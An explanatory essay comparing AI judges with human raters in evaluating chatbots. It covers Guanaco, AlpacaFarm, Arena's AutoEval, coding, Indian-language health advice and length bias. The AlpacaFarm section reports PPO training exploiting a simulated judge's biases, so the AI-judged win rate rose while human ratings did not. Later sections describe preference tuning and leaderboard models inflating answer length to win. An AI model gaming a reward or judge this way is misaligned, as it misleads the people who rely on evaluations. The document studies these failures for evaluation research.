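GPT-4 rated Llama 2-Chat at least eight points higher than human raters did, but on different prompts. GPT-4 judged answers to 584 prompts about helpfulness and 1,586 about safety. The human result covers only helpfulness, and its prompts included no coding or reasoning. *Llama 2* includes a warning that other prompts or instructions could give other results. The gap may be due partly to the judge and partly to the prompts, and the published figures don't separate the two.

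The human raters also agreed with each other least in close contests, such as the one with ChatGPT. Meta measured their agreement with a statistic called Gwet's AC2, on which 1 is perfect, and the scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 depending on the models.

### One model that people liked and GPT-4 did not

QLoRA is a method for fine-tuning large models with much less memory. Its developers used it to turn Meta's LLaMA models into a family of chatbots called Guanaco. They trained on the OpenAssistant replies that people had ranked highest and used no reinforcement learning. They compared eight chatbots on 80 prompts. Three crowd workers judged each pair of answers, GPT-4 judged the pairs separately, and the researchers converted each set of verdicts into Elo ratings. A 100-point Elo lead corresponds to a win rate of about 64%.

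| Chatbot | Human rating (rank) | GPT-4 rating (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1176 (1) | 1348 (1) |
| Guanaco-65B | 1023 (2) | 1022 (2) |
| Guanaco-7B | 1010 (3) | 879 (8) |
| Guanaco-33B | 1009 (4) | 992 (3) |
| Vicuna-13B | 984 (5) | 974 (4) |
| Guanaco-13B | 975 (6) | 913 (6) |
| ChatGPT | 916 (7) | 966 (5) |
| Bard | 909 (8) | 902 (7) |

The human and AI rankings agree on the order of 22 of the 28 pairs of models and disagree on six, for a Kendall's tau of 0.57. *QLoRA* gives 0.43, which doesn't match the ranks in its table. Five of the six disagreements involve Guanaco-7B, the smallest Guanaco model. Without it, tau would be 0.90.

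The human ratings imply that Guanaco-7B would beat ChatGPT 63% of the time, while GPT-4's ratings imply 38%.

The human result is open to doubt. People rated Guanaco-13B 35 points below Guanaco-7B, although the larger model was trained on the same data and would be expected to do better. The crowd workers agreed with each other only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.42. The researchers also disagreed with each other about many answers when they compared ChatGPT with Guanaco-65B themselves. But GPT-4 agreed even less with the human majority, with a kappa of 0.25. GPT-4 also rated Guanaco-7B last of seven on a larger set of 953 prompts. This suggests that its low rating on the first 80 prompts was not chance, though a bias against the model could also explain both ratings.

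The choice of prompts also affected the ranking. GPT-4 ranked ChatGPT fifth on the 80 prompts and second on the larger set of 953, although the models being compared were the same.

GPT-4 and the human raters both ranked GPT-4 first, but GPT-4 did so by a much wider margin. The human rating implies that GPT-4 would win 73% of the time against an opponent rated 1000, while GPT-4's rating of itself implies 88%. The researchers noted this as a possible bias but still considered GPT-4 a "somewhat reliable alternative" to human evaluation. That is fair for the ranking as a whole, but GPT-4's judgments would have been a poor guide for anyone deciding whether to use Guanaco-7B.

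### Training against a simulated judge

AlpacaFarm replaced human raters with simulated ones to make research on preference tuning cheaper. Its panel of 13 simulated raters provided preferences for training and evaluated the finished models. It also trained some models on crowd workers' preferences and had crowd workers evaluate those models. Raters compared every model's responses to 805 prompts with those of text-davinci-003.

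The two procedures ranked the methods in nearly the same order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.98. *AlpacaFarm* lists two exceptions.

One experiment compared two models that had only supervised fine-tuning. With human raters, the model trained on 10,000 examples had a win rate of 44.3%, and the model trained on 52,000 had 40.7%. Simulated raters reversed the order, with 36.7% for the first model and 39.2% for the second. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so neither set of ratings clearly favors one model. The human gap is about 1.5 standard errors of the difference, and the simulated gap is about one.

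In the other, crowd workers preferred a PPO model to ChatGPT by 55.1% to 52.9%, while the simulated raters preferred ChatGPT by 61.4% to 46.8%. But the crowd workers judged a PPO model trained on human preferences, and the simulated raters judged one trained on simulated preferences. When crowd workers evaluated a PPO model trained in simulation, they gave it 43%, compared with ChatGPT's 52.9%. So the verdicts don't reverse when both groups judge the same kind of PPO model.

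A more serious problem is that the two verdicts differed on whether PPO training improved the model. After PPO training on simulated preferences, the model's win rate with the simulated raters rose ten points, from 36.7% to 46.8%. Its win rate with people did not improve, going from 44% to 43%. The standard error on that change is about 2.5 points, so a small gain with people is possible, but a ten-point gain is very unlikely.

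Judged only by the AI verdicts, the experiment would have looked successful. The same panel provided both the training preferences and the evaluation, so PPO could raise the win rate by learning the panel's preferences and exploiting its biases.

PPO did much better with human raters when its training preferences came from sources other than the simulated panel. It scored 50% with them when trained on preferences from a single GPT-4 prompt, and 55% when trained on human preferences. The developers had deliberately made the panel inconsistent, by varying the raters and reversing a quarter of the training verdicts at random, because human preferences are inconsistent too. They accepted that the more realistic simulation produced worse models.

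They wanted this realism mostly because of over-optimization. Training a model to maximize a reward model's score usually improves its answers at first. Later the model starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and its answers get worse even as the score keeps rising. The developers looked for this pattern using preferences from crowd workers, the simulated panel and a single GPT-4 prompt. With the crowd workers and the panel, win rates rose and then fell. They didn't fall with the GPT-4 prompt, so researchers relying on it would have thought they could safely train for much longer.

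The GPT-4 prompt also made best-of-1024 look much better than PPO. Best-of-1024 generates 1,024 answers and keeps the one with the highest reward score. Human raters put PPO ahead, with 55.1% to 50.7% for best-of-1024. Yet the prompt matched the human majority on 65% of individual verdicts, nearly as often as an additional human rater did (66%), so its agreement rate did not reveal either error.

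*AlpacaFarm* suggests that human inconsistency may have contributed to over-optimization, since a reward model trained on inconsistent verdicts makes more mistakes for the model being trained to exploit. A single human verdict differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time, compared with 10% for GPT-4. But the source of each model's training preferences also judged that model, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-4 would have noticed models trained on human preferences getting worse.

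### Cases where the results matched

Xie and colleagues at Tencent compared eleven chatbots on questions covering hundreds of kinds of task. Raters could say that either answer was better, that both were good or that both were bad. Two people agreed 63% of the time. When GPT-4 scored each answer separately and the researchers converted its scores into verdicts, it matched the human majority 41% of the time. Random guessing among the four options would give 25%.

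The published average for GPT-4's direct comparisons is lower, at 36%. This figure looks wrong, because the results for the six areas of the test average 43%, so direct comparison was probably no worse than separate scoring.

GPT-4's agreement with human raters was especially low on reasoning questions. It matched them only 40% to 45% of the time, depending on the method, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4 couldn't solve some of the questions and missed small errors in the reasoning behind correct answers. In long conversations, its input included only the previous exchange, although some questions depended on what the user had said ten exchanges earlier.

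Even so, GPT-4 ranked the three chatbots that people had scored individually in the same order as people did. Human raters gave full marks to 35% of GPT-4's answers, 27% of ChatGPT's and 18% of ChatGLM-6B's. GPT-4's average scores for the same models were 8.44, 8.15 and 6.39 out of ten. The two verdicts differed only in conversation, where GPT-4 scored ChatGPT slightly above itself (5.80 against 5.63) but people preferred GPT-4. However, the three models differed so much in quality that ranking them was an easy test.

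Xie and colleagues also used an unusual definition of win rate for pairwise comparisons. An equally good pair counts as half a win for each model, but an equally bad pair counts for neither. If A wins 40 comparisons out of 100, B wins 30, ten are equally good and 20 are equally bad, then A's win rate is 45% and B's is 35%. Because the two rates don't have to add up to 100%, a model can have a win rate below 50% and still beat the other.

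Doostmohammadi and colleagues tested models that were closer to one another, made by fine-tuning three base models on instructions in English, Swedish or both. The models answered 300 prompts from 20 kinds of task. Three bilingual raters and GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 3 for correctness, naturalness and relevance to the prompt, which included following the required format. On correctness, the average human score differed from GPT-4's by only 1.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the model that people rated best was also at or near the top of GPT-4's ranking.

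Human raters and GPT-4 disagreed about which model gave more relevant answers. With English training and English prompts, people gave GPT-SW3, a model built mainly for the Nordic languages, 79 out of 100 and LLaMA2-13B 73, while GPT-4 gave them 70 and 80. When GPT-SW3 had trained on both languages, GPT-4 also rated its English answers 13 points lower than people did, so the first result was probably not due to chance. The researchers did not explain the disagreement and concentrated on correctness, which they considered the most important criterion.

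GPT-4's good performance on correctness also depended on having a reference answer. Doostmohammadi and colleagues measured how often GPT-4 and people ranked a pair of answers the same way, including ties. In English, this fell from 81% with reference answers to 62% without them, and GPT-4 became too generous. Preference tuning experiments typically use open-ended requests with no reference answer, so the lower figure is more relevant to them.

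### Which experiments get a human check

These cases are a selected sample, so they can't show how often human and AI verdicts differ. The table includes only studies with published human ratings, and some were included precisely because the two verdicts differed.

AI judges also influence which models people get to evaluate. AlpacaFarm left two methods out of its human evaluation because they had performed poorly with simulated judges during development. It also reports no human result for DPO, although DPO tied with PPO for the best simulated win rate among the preference tuning methods. Meta used its reward models to choose among versions of Llama 2-Chat and asked people to evaluate only the major ones. When researchers select models this way, human evaluation can show that the judge overrated a model they kept, but not that it underrated one they rejected.

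The choice of human raters can affect the comparison too. *AlpacaFarm* tested 34 crowd workers and kept the 16 who agreed with its developers' verdicts more than 70% of the time. This probably removed careless raters, but it may also have removed careful ones with different tastes.

Researchers often run a human study to show that their AI judge is reliable, as the DPO team did when it chose between two prompts for GPT-4. A team that finds a large disagreement can improve the prompt and report the better result. This is sensible, but it makes published judges look more reliable than untested ones. It is hard to know how often this happens. To estimate reliability more fairly, researchers would need to commit to a human evaluation of every model before seeing the AI judge's verdicts.

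A human study may also cover only part of what the AI judge decides. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger et al., 2026) tested a way of getting more varied answers from a model without retraining it. The method's creative writing got higher automatic scores for both variety and quality than that of other methods. The paper also reports that AI judges' scores correlated with human annotations, but that check was on a different task, writing persuasive arguments. It supports using AI judges for arguments, but doesn't show whether people would have preferred the method's creative writing.

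## How well do current AI judges reproduce human rankings?

In the reversals described so far, the judge was GPT-4 or an older model. In November 2026, Han and Kim compared five newer judges with Arena's human voters. Two ranked nine chatbots almost exactly as the voters did, two did moderately well, and one did little better than chance.

Han and Kim preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses, sample, prompt and analysis before they requested the verdicts. Their main hypothesis, a common reading of earlier work by Gera, Gao and their colleagues, was that judges disagree with people on many single answers but still rank models well. For it to hold, the median kappa across judges had to be below 0.6 and the median tau above 0.8.

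The study used 4,000 battles (Arena's word for one visitor's comparison of two answers) from April to July 2025. The battles covered 33 pairings of nine models, with about 120 battles per pairing. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, and a model won only if the judge chose it both times.

| Judge | Kappa | Tau | Model pairs in the wrong order, out of 36 | Same verdict in both orders |
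|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 | 85.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 | 87.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 | 89.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 | 78.5% |

The median kappa was 0.22, as low as predicted, but the median tau was 0.67, below the threshold, so the hypothesis failed. Without GPT-6 Luna, the median tau would have been 0.78, still too low. A majority vote of all five judges also had a tau of 0.78, lower than Haiku or Flash-Lite alone. Results were similar for English and non-English prompts.

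A kappa of 0.22 understates agreement because Han and Kim kept only human votes that picked a winner, so every tie from a judge counts as a disagreement. If voters chose the left and right answers equally often, the kappas imply that, when the judges picked a winner, Flash-Lite matched the voter about 70% of the time, Haiku 69%, Sonnet 64%, Opus 63% and Luna 54%. Flash-Lite's rate is about the same as GPT-4's on closely matched models in MT-Bench in 2023, though the prompts and models were different.

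Opus and Sonnet, the two larger Anthropic models, matched the voters less well than the cheaper Haiku and Flash-Lite. Opus was the most consistent judge when the answers swapped places, so consistency was a poor guide to agreement with people. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may care more about correctness and less about presentation than casual voters do. They didn't test this, but if it's true, Opus may be the better judge of quality despite its lower tau. The models also ran with different reasoning settings. Opus and Sonnet did a little reasoning before answering, while Haiku did none and Flash-Lite ran at its minimum setting.

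### Which companies' models the judges favoured

Han and Kim also measured how much more or less often each judge favoured a company's models than the voters did. The table gives the difference in win rate, in percentage points.

| Judge | Anthropic models | Google models | OpenAI models | Mistral model | Alibaba model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 | −15.9 | −19.0 |
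| Sonnet 5.5 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 | −15.4 | −16.9 |
| Haiku 4.5 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −6.6 | −3.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 | −12.5 | −14.5 |
| Flash-Lite | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 | −10.5 | −6.2 |

Arena has found that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. In this table, Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured their own companies' models. But Haiku marked down models from Anthropic, which makes it, and Luna, an OpenAI model, strongly favoured Anthropic's, so bias towards the judge's own company can't explain the results.

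The table helps explain the rankings. Voters put Google and OpenAI models in the top four places and Anthropic's three models in the bottom three. Haiku and Flash-Lite leaned towards Google and OpenAI and away from Anthropic, which mostly widened gaps that voters also saw. Luna leaned the other way, which raised the models that voters ranked lowest. Opus and Sonnet ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, while voters ranked it seventh.

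So the high tau of Haiku and Flash-Lite may be partly due to the choice of models. If voters had preferred Anthropic's models, the same leanings could have put many pairs in the wrong order. But the figures are also consistent with Haiku and Flash-Lite having detected the same differences as the voters with fewer random errors, which would widen the gaps too.

The votes are a limited reference. Each battle has only one visitor's vote, and the visitors compared models that are older than most of the judges, so the results may not carry over to newer models.

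### What a second judge adds

Researchers without human votes often check a result by repeating the comparison with another company's model as the judge. Han and Kim tested this check with Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite, the cheap judges from the three companies. They used the 23 pairings in which the human votes had a statistically clear winner, and counted a judge's conclusion only if it was statistically clear too.

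| Source of the conclusion | Pairings with a clear conclusion | Matched the voters |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku alone | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite alone | 23 | 22 |
| Luna alone | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |

Precision, the share of conclusions that match the voters', averaged 0.80 for single judges and 0.90 for pairs of judges. The gain was statistically significant and confirmed the hypothesis that replication helps, but it came entirely from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Combining Haiku and Flash-Lite did not improve precision, because they reached the same conclusion on all 23 pairings, including one that was wrong.

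Using Luna to check Haiku's conclusions would also have left a researcher with only eight of 23, and a slightly smaller share of those eight would have been right than of the original 23. If two judges often disagree, at least one of them is probably unreliable, but the disagreement doesn't reveal which one. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since both may make the same mistake.

Shared mistakes are hard to measure with one vote per battle. In the 2,351 battles where all three cheap judges picked a winner, all three disagreed with the voter 15.8% of the time. If their disagreements with voters were independent, the figure would be 3.5%. A bias shared by the judges could explain the gap, but so could voters picking answers that most readers would consider worse, since every good judge would disagree with those votes. Across whole pairings, where many votes average out, the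 three judges shared only one wrong conclusion out of 23. Much of the overlap is therefore probably due to odd individual votes.

The replication result depends heavily on Luna, which Han and Kim ran with its reasoning turned off, so they can't tell whether the model or the setting caused its poor results. Their registered plan also included a sixth judge, an open-weight model, which they dropped after seeing the Anthropic judges' results. Their reason was practical (they didn't open another hosting account), but with so few judges, one more could have changed the average noticeably. They didn't test whether large models from different companies make better checks on each other.

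### Why more verdicts didn't settle some pairings

When a result is unclear, evaluators can collect more verdicts. Han and Kim ran their sampling test on the judges as well as the voters, to see whether 25, 50 or 100 verdicts were enough to identify the voters' winner in at least 95% of samples. They used the 23 pairings that voters had decided by at least 60 to 40.

Haiku and Flash-Lite reached the 95% mark with 25 verdicts on 22 of the pairings, which is better than the human votes, which needed 50 or more on eight pairings. Sonnet failed to reach it on six pairings, Opus on eight and Luna on 16.

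In some of those cases, the judge's win rate for the model that voters preferred was below 50%. Suppose voters prefer model A, but the judge would choose A in only 45% of an unlimited number of comparisons. The chance that most of its verdicts favour A is about 31% with 25 verdicts and 13% with 100, so collecting more verdicts makes the judge more likely to name the wrong winner. In other cases, the win rate was too close to 50% for 100 verdicts to show which model the judge preferred, and a larger sample might have shown a preference for either one.

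Han and Kim advise collecting a small set of human votes first and using it to find a judge that suits the task. In their data, the choice of judge mattered more than the number of verdicts.

### A judge trained on the votes

The judges in Han and Kim's study received a short prompt and no information about what Arena's voters like. In July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which replaces the prompted judge with a reward model trained on millions of the site's votes.

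Arena converts the difference between the reward model's scores for two answers into a probability, using the Bradley–Terry formula, and counts that probability as a fractional vote. To rank a new model, Arena samples real prompts and answers from the site, generates the new model's answers to the same prompts, and uses the reward model to compute a vote on each pair. It then combines these votes with human votes on the other models. The new model gets a provisional score in under an hour, and Arena updates the score when enough people have voted.

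The reward model predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than prompted Gemini 3 models and GPT-5 do. Training could not have produced this gain if the votes that prompted judges fail to predict were random, so some of the disagreement between prompted judges and voters must come from tastes that many voters share.

To test the rankings, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models released later. The correlation with the ranking from live votes was above 0.98. That is higher than Han and Kim's median tau of 0.67, but the two figures may not be on the same scale, because Arena doesn't specify which correlation it used. Han and Kim also calculated Spearman's correlation, which is usually higher than tau, and it was 0.97 for both Haiku and Flash-Lite.

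AutoEval's results on pairs of models are more impressive. Across more than 40 new models, it picked the better model in a pair more than 90% of the time when their scores differed by over 10 points, and every time when they differed by over 15. On Arena's scale, a 10-point lead corresponds to a win rate of only about 51.4%. The judges that Gao and colleagues tested were already much less reliable on pairs about 40 points apart.

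Arena has a commercial interest in these results, because a fast automatic score is easier to sell if customers believe it matches human votes. In LMArena's *AI Evaluations* (2025), the company offered paid evaluations to AI labs and other businesses and promised to use the same method for every model. By June 2026, Arena had reached an annualized run rate of $100 million.

More importantly, Arena trains the reward model to match voters' preferences, not to identify correct answers. If voters tend to choose a confident answer with a factual mistake, a reward model that matches them perfectly will score that answer higher too. In July 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard that accounts for factual accuracy as well as preference, which would add little if votes already captured accuracy. AutoEval is a good way to predict what Arena's visitors will prefer, but using it to check whether they are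 mistaken would be circular because its reward model is trained to agree with them.

Even to predict votes, it needs regular retraining, because voters' expectations change and newer models differ in subtler ways. Ties are also a problem, because a voter may call one when both answers are good or when both are bad. Arena also considers coding hard to score, because a vote may depend on whether the code works, how the result looks and how pleasant it is to use.

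### Programmers and judges weigh code differently

Coding is also difficult for prompted judges. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method called TRACE and used it to compare 13 judges with programmers' real choices. About 500 choices came from each of three settings: code completions that appear while a programmer types, edits to a highlighted piece of code, and answers to coding requests on Arena. The judges included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 (both from 2025), models trained specifically for judging, and two reward models.

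The best judge in each setting matched the programmer 68% of the time on completions, 67% on chat and 56% on edits. Guessing would give 50%, so the best judges were only 6 to 18 points above chance.

Even these figures overstate the judges' accuracy, because they leave out every pair on which the judge changed its verdict when the order of the answers was reversed. Atla Selene 1, the best judge on chat with 67% accuracy, gave a valid and consistent verdict on only about 36% of the chat pairs. If the other pairs count as errors, its accuracy falls to 24%, and GPT-5 mini becomes the best chat judge with 58%.

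Programmers don't always agree with each other either. On 30 examples from each setting, the majority of a group of human annotators matched the original programmer on 83% of completions, 67% of edits and 70% of chat answers. With so few examples, each figure has a standard error of 7 to 9 points. The judges clearly fell short on completions, but on chat the best judges may do about as well as another person could.

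To find out why judges and programmers disagreed, Mittal and colleagues drew up a list of criteria, such as clarity and error handling. They based it partly on three engineers' written explanations of their choices. GPT-5.1 marked which answer in each pair better met each criterion. The researchers then estimated how much weight the programmers and each judge gave each criterion by fitting one statistical model to the programmers' choices and a separate one to each judge's.

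On code completions, judges gave more weight than programmers did to matching the expected logic, and less to being explicit and easy to read. In one example, the programmer chose a completion that spelled out the starting case, while five of the eight judges with consistent verdicts preferred a shorter version that left it implicit. In chat, judges put too much weight on explanations of the code and too little on solutions tailored to the problem. In edits, they tended to undervalue clarity, although one judge, Skywork Critic, valued it more than the programmers did.

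Some of these differences may arise because the judge lacks information. A programmer knows the team's conventions and has to maintain the code, while the judge sees only the surrounding file. A better model wouldn't necessarily close this gap. The estimates are also rough because they rest on 500 examples per setting and on another language model's reading of the criteria.

High scores on general tests of judges didn't guarantee good results here. Skywork Critic had the highest published RewardBench score among the judges compared, but its overall accuracy on completions and edits was middling.

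### Indian languages and health advice

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues at Microsoft Research found in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) that AI judges can agree with each other as much as human raters do and still disagree with those raters. The study used 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people rated every answer, and five AI judges, including GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, rated the same answers on the same scales.

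The first three columns of figures below are average correlations between two raters' scores. The last column is the geometric mean of the first two, which are the correlations within each group. The correlation between a judge and a person would be about this high if judges and people were rating the same underlying quality, each with their own random errors.

| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person | Expected from random errors alone |
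|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar and naturalness | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Invented content | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Meeting the task's requirements | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

On the first two criteria, the AI judges agreed with people far less than would be expected from random errors alone, so they were probably rating something partly different. On the third, the only criterion with answers that raters could check, most of this shortfall disappeared. The best single judge agreed with the average of two human raters about as well as the third rater did.

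If Mukherjee and colleagues had compared each judge with the average of all three people, the last criterion's correlation would have risen from 0.42 to 0.52, above the 0.47 correlation between two people. The judges would have looked better than human raters only because an average of three ratings contains less noise than a single rating.

The gap was wider for health advice. In 2,430 pairwise comparisons in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, the kappa between two judges averaged 0.445, while the kappa between a judge and the human verdicts was 0.128. In the examples the researchers examined, judges rewarded medical completeness, while people cared more about whether care was affordable and the answer reassuring.

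The health dataset merges the ratings of 15 people without identifying who gave which, so no one can calculate how well they agreed with each other. By the same rough reasoning as in the table, random errors alone could explain the 0.128 only if the kappa between two people were about 0.04, which is almost no agreement. That seems unlikely, but the data can't rule it out.

Results also varied by language. On the everyday questions, the correlation between two judges exceeded the correlation between a judge and a person by 0.227 in Bengali and by only 0.005 in Telugu. Each of these languages had about 150 answers, so the exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain. Still, a judge validated in one language may need a separate check in another.

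Training on human ratings of health answers helped much less than one might expect from Arena's results. Mukherjee and colleagues tuned three open models on up to 5,683 of these ratings, far fewer than Arena's millions of votes. For Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages, tuning alone raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.106 to at most 0.136. With human-rated examples in the prompt, the tuned versions reached up to 0.184, but the untuned model also reached 0.184 with up to three examples. GPT-5.5 reached 0.123 without examples.

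## How much of the gap does answer length explain?

AI judges tend to prefer longer answers, but so do people, often with good reason, since a longer answer may contain more of what the user needs. When the aim is to reproduce human win rates, length causes an error only if the judge favours it more or less than people do. Rewarding padding is an error whether or not people do it too. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) illustrates the problem with two answers about whether 3.8 or 3.11 is larger. The short answer is correct, and the long one, which opens with "As we all know, in mathematics", is wrong.

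Comparing how much AI judges and people favour longer answers requires ratings from both on the same pairs. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, collected ratings from people and twelve AI judges on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. On overall quality, counting ties as half, people favoured the longer answer 67.8% of the time and the judges 71.0%, so people shared most of the judges' preference for length.

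The gap between the judges and people depended on how much the answers differed in length. When the lengths differed by less than a quarter, the judges chose the longer answer about as often as people did (0.2 points less). When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, the judges chose it 9.1 points more often than people did. Some of that gap may be due to what the longer answers contained rather than their length. Only one annotator compared each pair, so the study can't show how often a second person would have disagreed.

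These figures convert easily into win rates. Suppose a judge favours longer answers by *h* points more than people do, and model A writes the longer answer in a share *q* of comparisons. A gains *h* points where its answer is longer and loses *h* where it is shorter, so the judge overstates its win rate by

$$h(2q - 1)$$

When *h* is 3.2 points and A's answer is longer in 80% of comparisons, the error is 1.9 points. If A always writes at least twice as much as its opponent, the error is about 9 points, which would turn a 45% win rate with human raters into 54% with the judge. Length therefore explains little of the gap when two models write similar amounts, but it could explain a reversal when one has become much wordier.

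### How preference tuning lengthens answers

DPO can turn a slight preference for length in its training data into a large one. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on each of two sets of human preferences. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens (words or pieces of words) and rejected ones 75.7 in the set of conversations with an assistant, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in the set of Reddit summaries. After DPO, the models' answers were about twice as long as those in the data.

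A model tuned with DPO has an implicit reward, which for answer *y* to prompt *x* is

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the tuned model and the original model give to the answer, and β controls how closely the tuned model stays to the original. An answer has a high implicit reward if training made it much more likely. This reward had little or no relation to length on the answers in the training data. But the tuned models wrote answers unlike any in the data, and on those answers the reward rose with length, which explained 30% to 46% of its variation.

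Park and colleagues then added a length penalty to DPO. The penalty makes the model learn less from pairs in which the longer answer won and more from pairs in which the shorter one did. On the conversations, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of the answers within the first tenth of a pass through the data. Its win rate peaked at that point, but the answers kept getting longer. With the penalty, the win rate rose steadily and ended higher, and the answers were little more than half as long. GPT-4 was the only judge, but a bias towards longer answers would have favoured ordinary DPO, so that bias can't explain this result.

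Longer answers also tend to win in other preference data. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) examined 14 widely used datasets and found that the preferred answers were generally longer than the rejected ones. They also had ten reward models score concise, ordinary and detailed answers from GPT-4. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. A model tuned with such a reward model will probably learn to write longer answers, and a judge with the same bias will count the extra length as an improvement.

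### Estimating the win rate at equal length

AlpacaEval's developers at first made no correction for length, because the people in their data had similar biases. But once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, models could climb it by writing more. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues measured how easy this was in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) by telling models either to be as concise as possible or to "Answer with as much detail as possible." They always compared the results with GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers.

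| Model | Concise, raw | Concise, length-controlled | Ordinary, raw | Ordinary, length-controlled | Detailed, raw | Detailed, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |

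One sentence in the prompt moved GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by 41 points. After the correction, the range was about 10 points.

The length-controlled win rate comes from a logistic regression, a formula that predicts the chance of one of two outcomes. Here the outcome is whether the judge prefers model *m* to the baseline *b* on prompt *x*:

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

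The first term, $\theta_m - \theta_b$, is the difference in general strength, much as in the Bradley–Terry model. In the second, Δ is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, σ is the standard deviation of that difference across prompts, and φ is the weight the judge appears to give it. The tanh function flattens large differences, so a gap of three standard deviations counts only 31% more than a gap of one. The last term accounts for some prompts being harder than others for the baseline, and $\gamma_x$ is the prompt's difficulty.

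Dubois and colleagues estimate prompt difficulties from all the models on the leaderboard together, then fit the other terms separately for each model. To correct for length, they set the second term to zero, as if both answers were equally long, and average the model's predicted chance of winning across AlpacaEval's 805 prompts.

For example, suppose the model's answer to a prompt is one standard deviation longer, the strength term is −0.85, and φ is 0.29. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the length term is 0.29 × 0.76 = 0.22. If we leave out the difficulty term, the total is −0.63, which the logistic function converts into a 35% chance of winning. If we also leave out the length term, the total is −0.85 and the chance falls to 30%.

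A real model on the leaderboard, a version of Mistral tuned with DPO, fell by about as much. It submitted the best of 16 attempts at each prompt, and its answers averaged 2,616 characters, compared with 2,049 for the baseline and 1,388 for Claude 3 Opus. The correction lowered its win rate from 34.9% to 30.0% and raised Claude 3 Opus's from 29.0% to 40.4%, which put Claude 3 Opus well ahead.

Across 38 models that were also on Arena, the length correction raised the Spearman correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena's voters saw the answers at their real lengths. If AlpacaEval's judge had favoured length only as much as they did, removing the effect of length should have made the rankings match less well. The improvement therefore suggests that the judge favoured length more than the voters did, though the evidence falls slightly short of the usual standard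 for significance (*p* = 0.07).

Correcting for length can also affect which training method looks better. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) used DPO to tune an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of answers from two small Qwen models, one twice the size of the other. In one version, the larger Qwen's answer always counted as the winner. In the other, GPT-4o picked the winners, and it chose the larger Qwen's answer 80.5% of the time. The two tuned models had nearly the same average over 11 benchmarks (63.4 and 62.9), but the one trained on GPT-4o's choices did worse on length-controlled AlpacaEval.

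The model's answers were about 200 characters longer than its rival's. Geng and colleagues suggest that it had learned GPT-4o's preference for longer answers and that AlpacaEval's length correction then penalized it. This explanation is incomplete, because a correction that only removes the benefit of length should not put longer answers at a disadvantage. The model scored lower than its rival, so either its answers were worse at equal length or the correction was too strong.

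### Comparing answers of similar length

Researchers can compare answers of about equal length instead of adjusting the win rate afterwards. Hu and colleagues built a test, AdapAlpaca, to do this. They had GPT-4 Turbo write five sets of reference answers to AlpacaEval's prompts, ranging from under 200 words to 800–1,000 words. The test compares each answer from the model being tested with the reference answer in the same length range.

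To explain why length matters, they first propose that an answer's quality is the sum of its desirability and its information mass. Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they measure by conditional entropy, a statistical estimate of how much the answer adds to the prompt.

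To test the theory, they changed GPT-4 Turbo's answers and had the same model judge them against the originals. Repeating an answer three times made it longer without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. References averaging 146 words won 21% of the time, those averaging 708 words won 71%, and those averaging 913 words won 67%. This judge evidently preferred answers with more information, up to a point, and didn't reward length alone.

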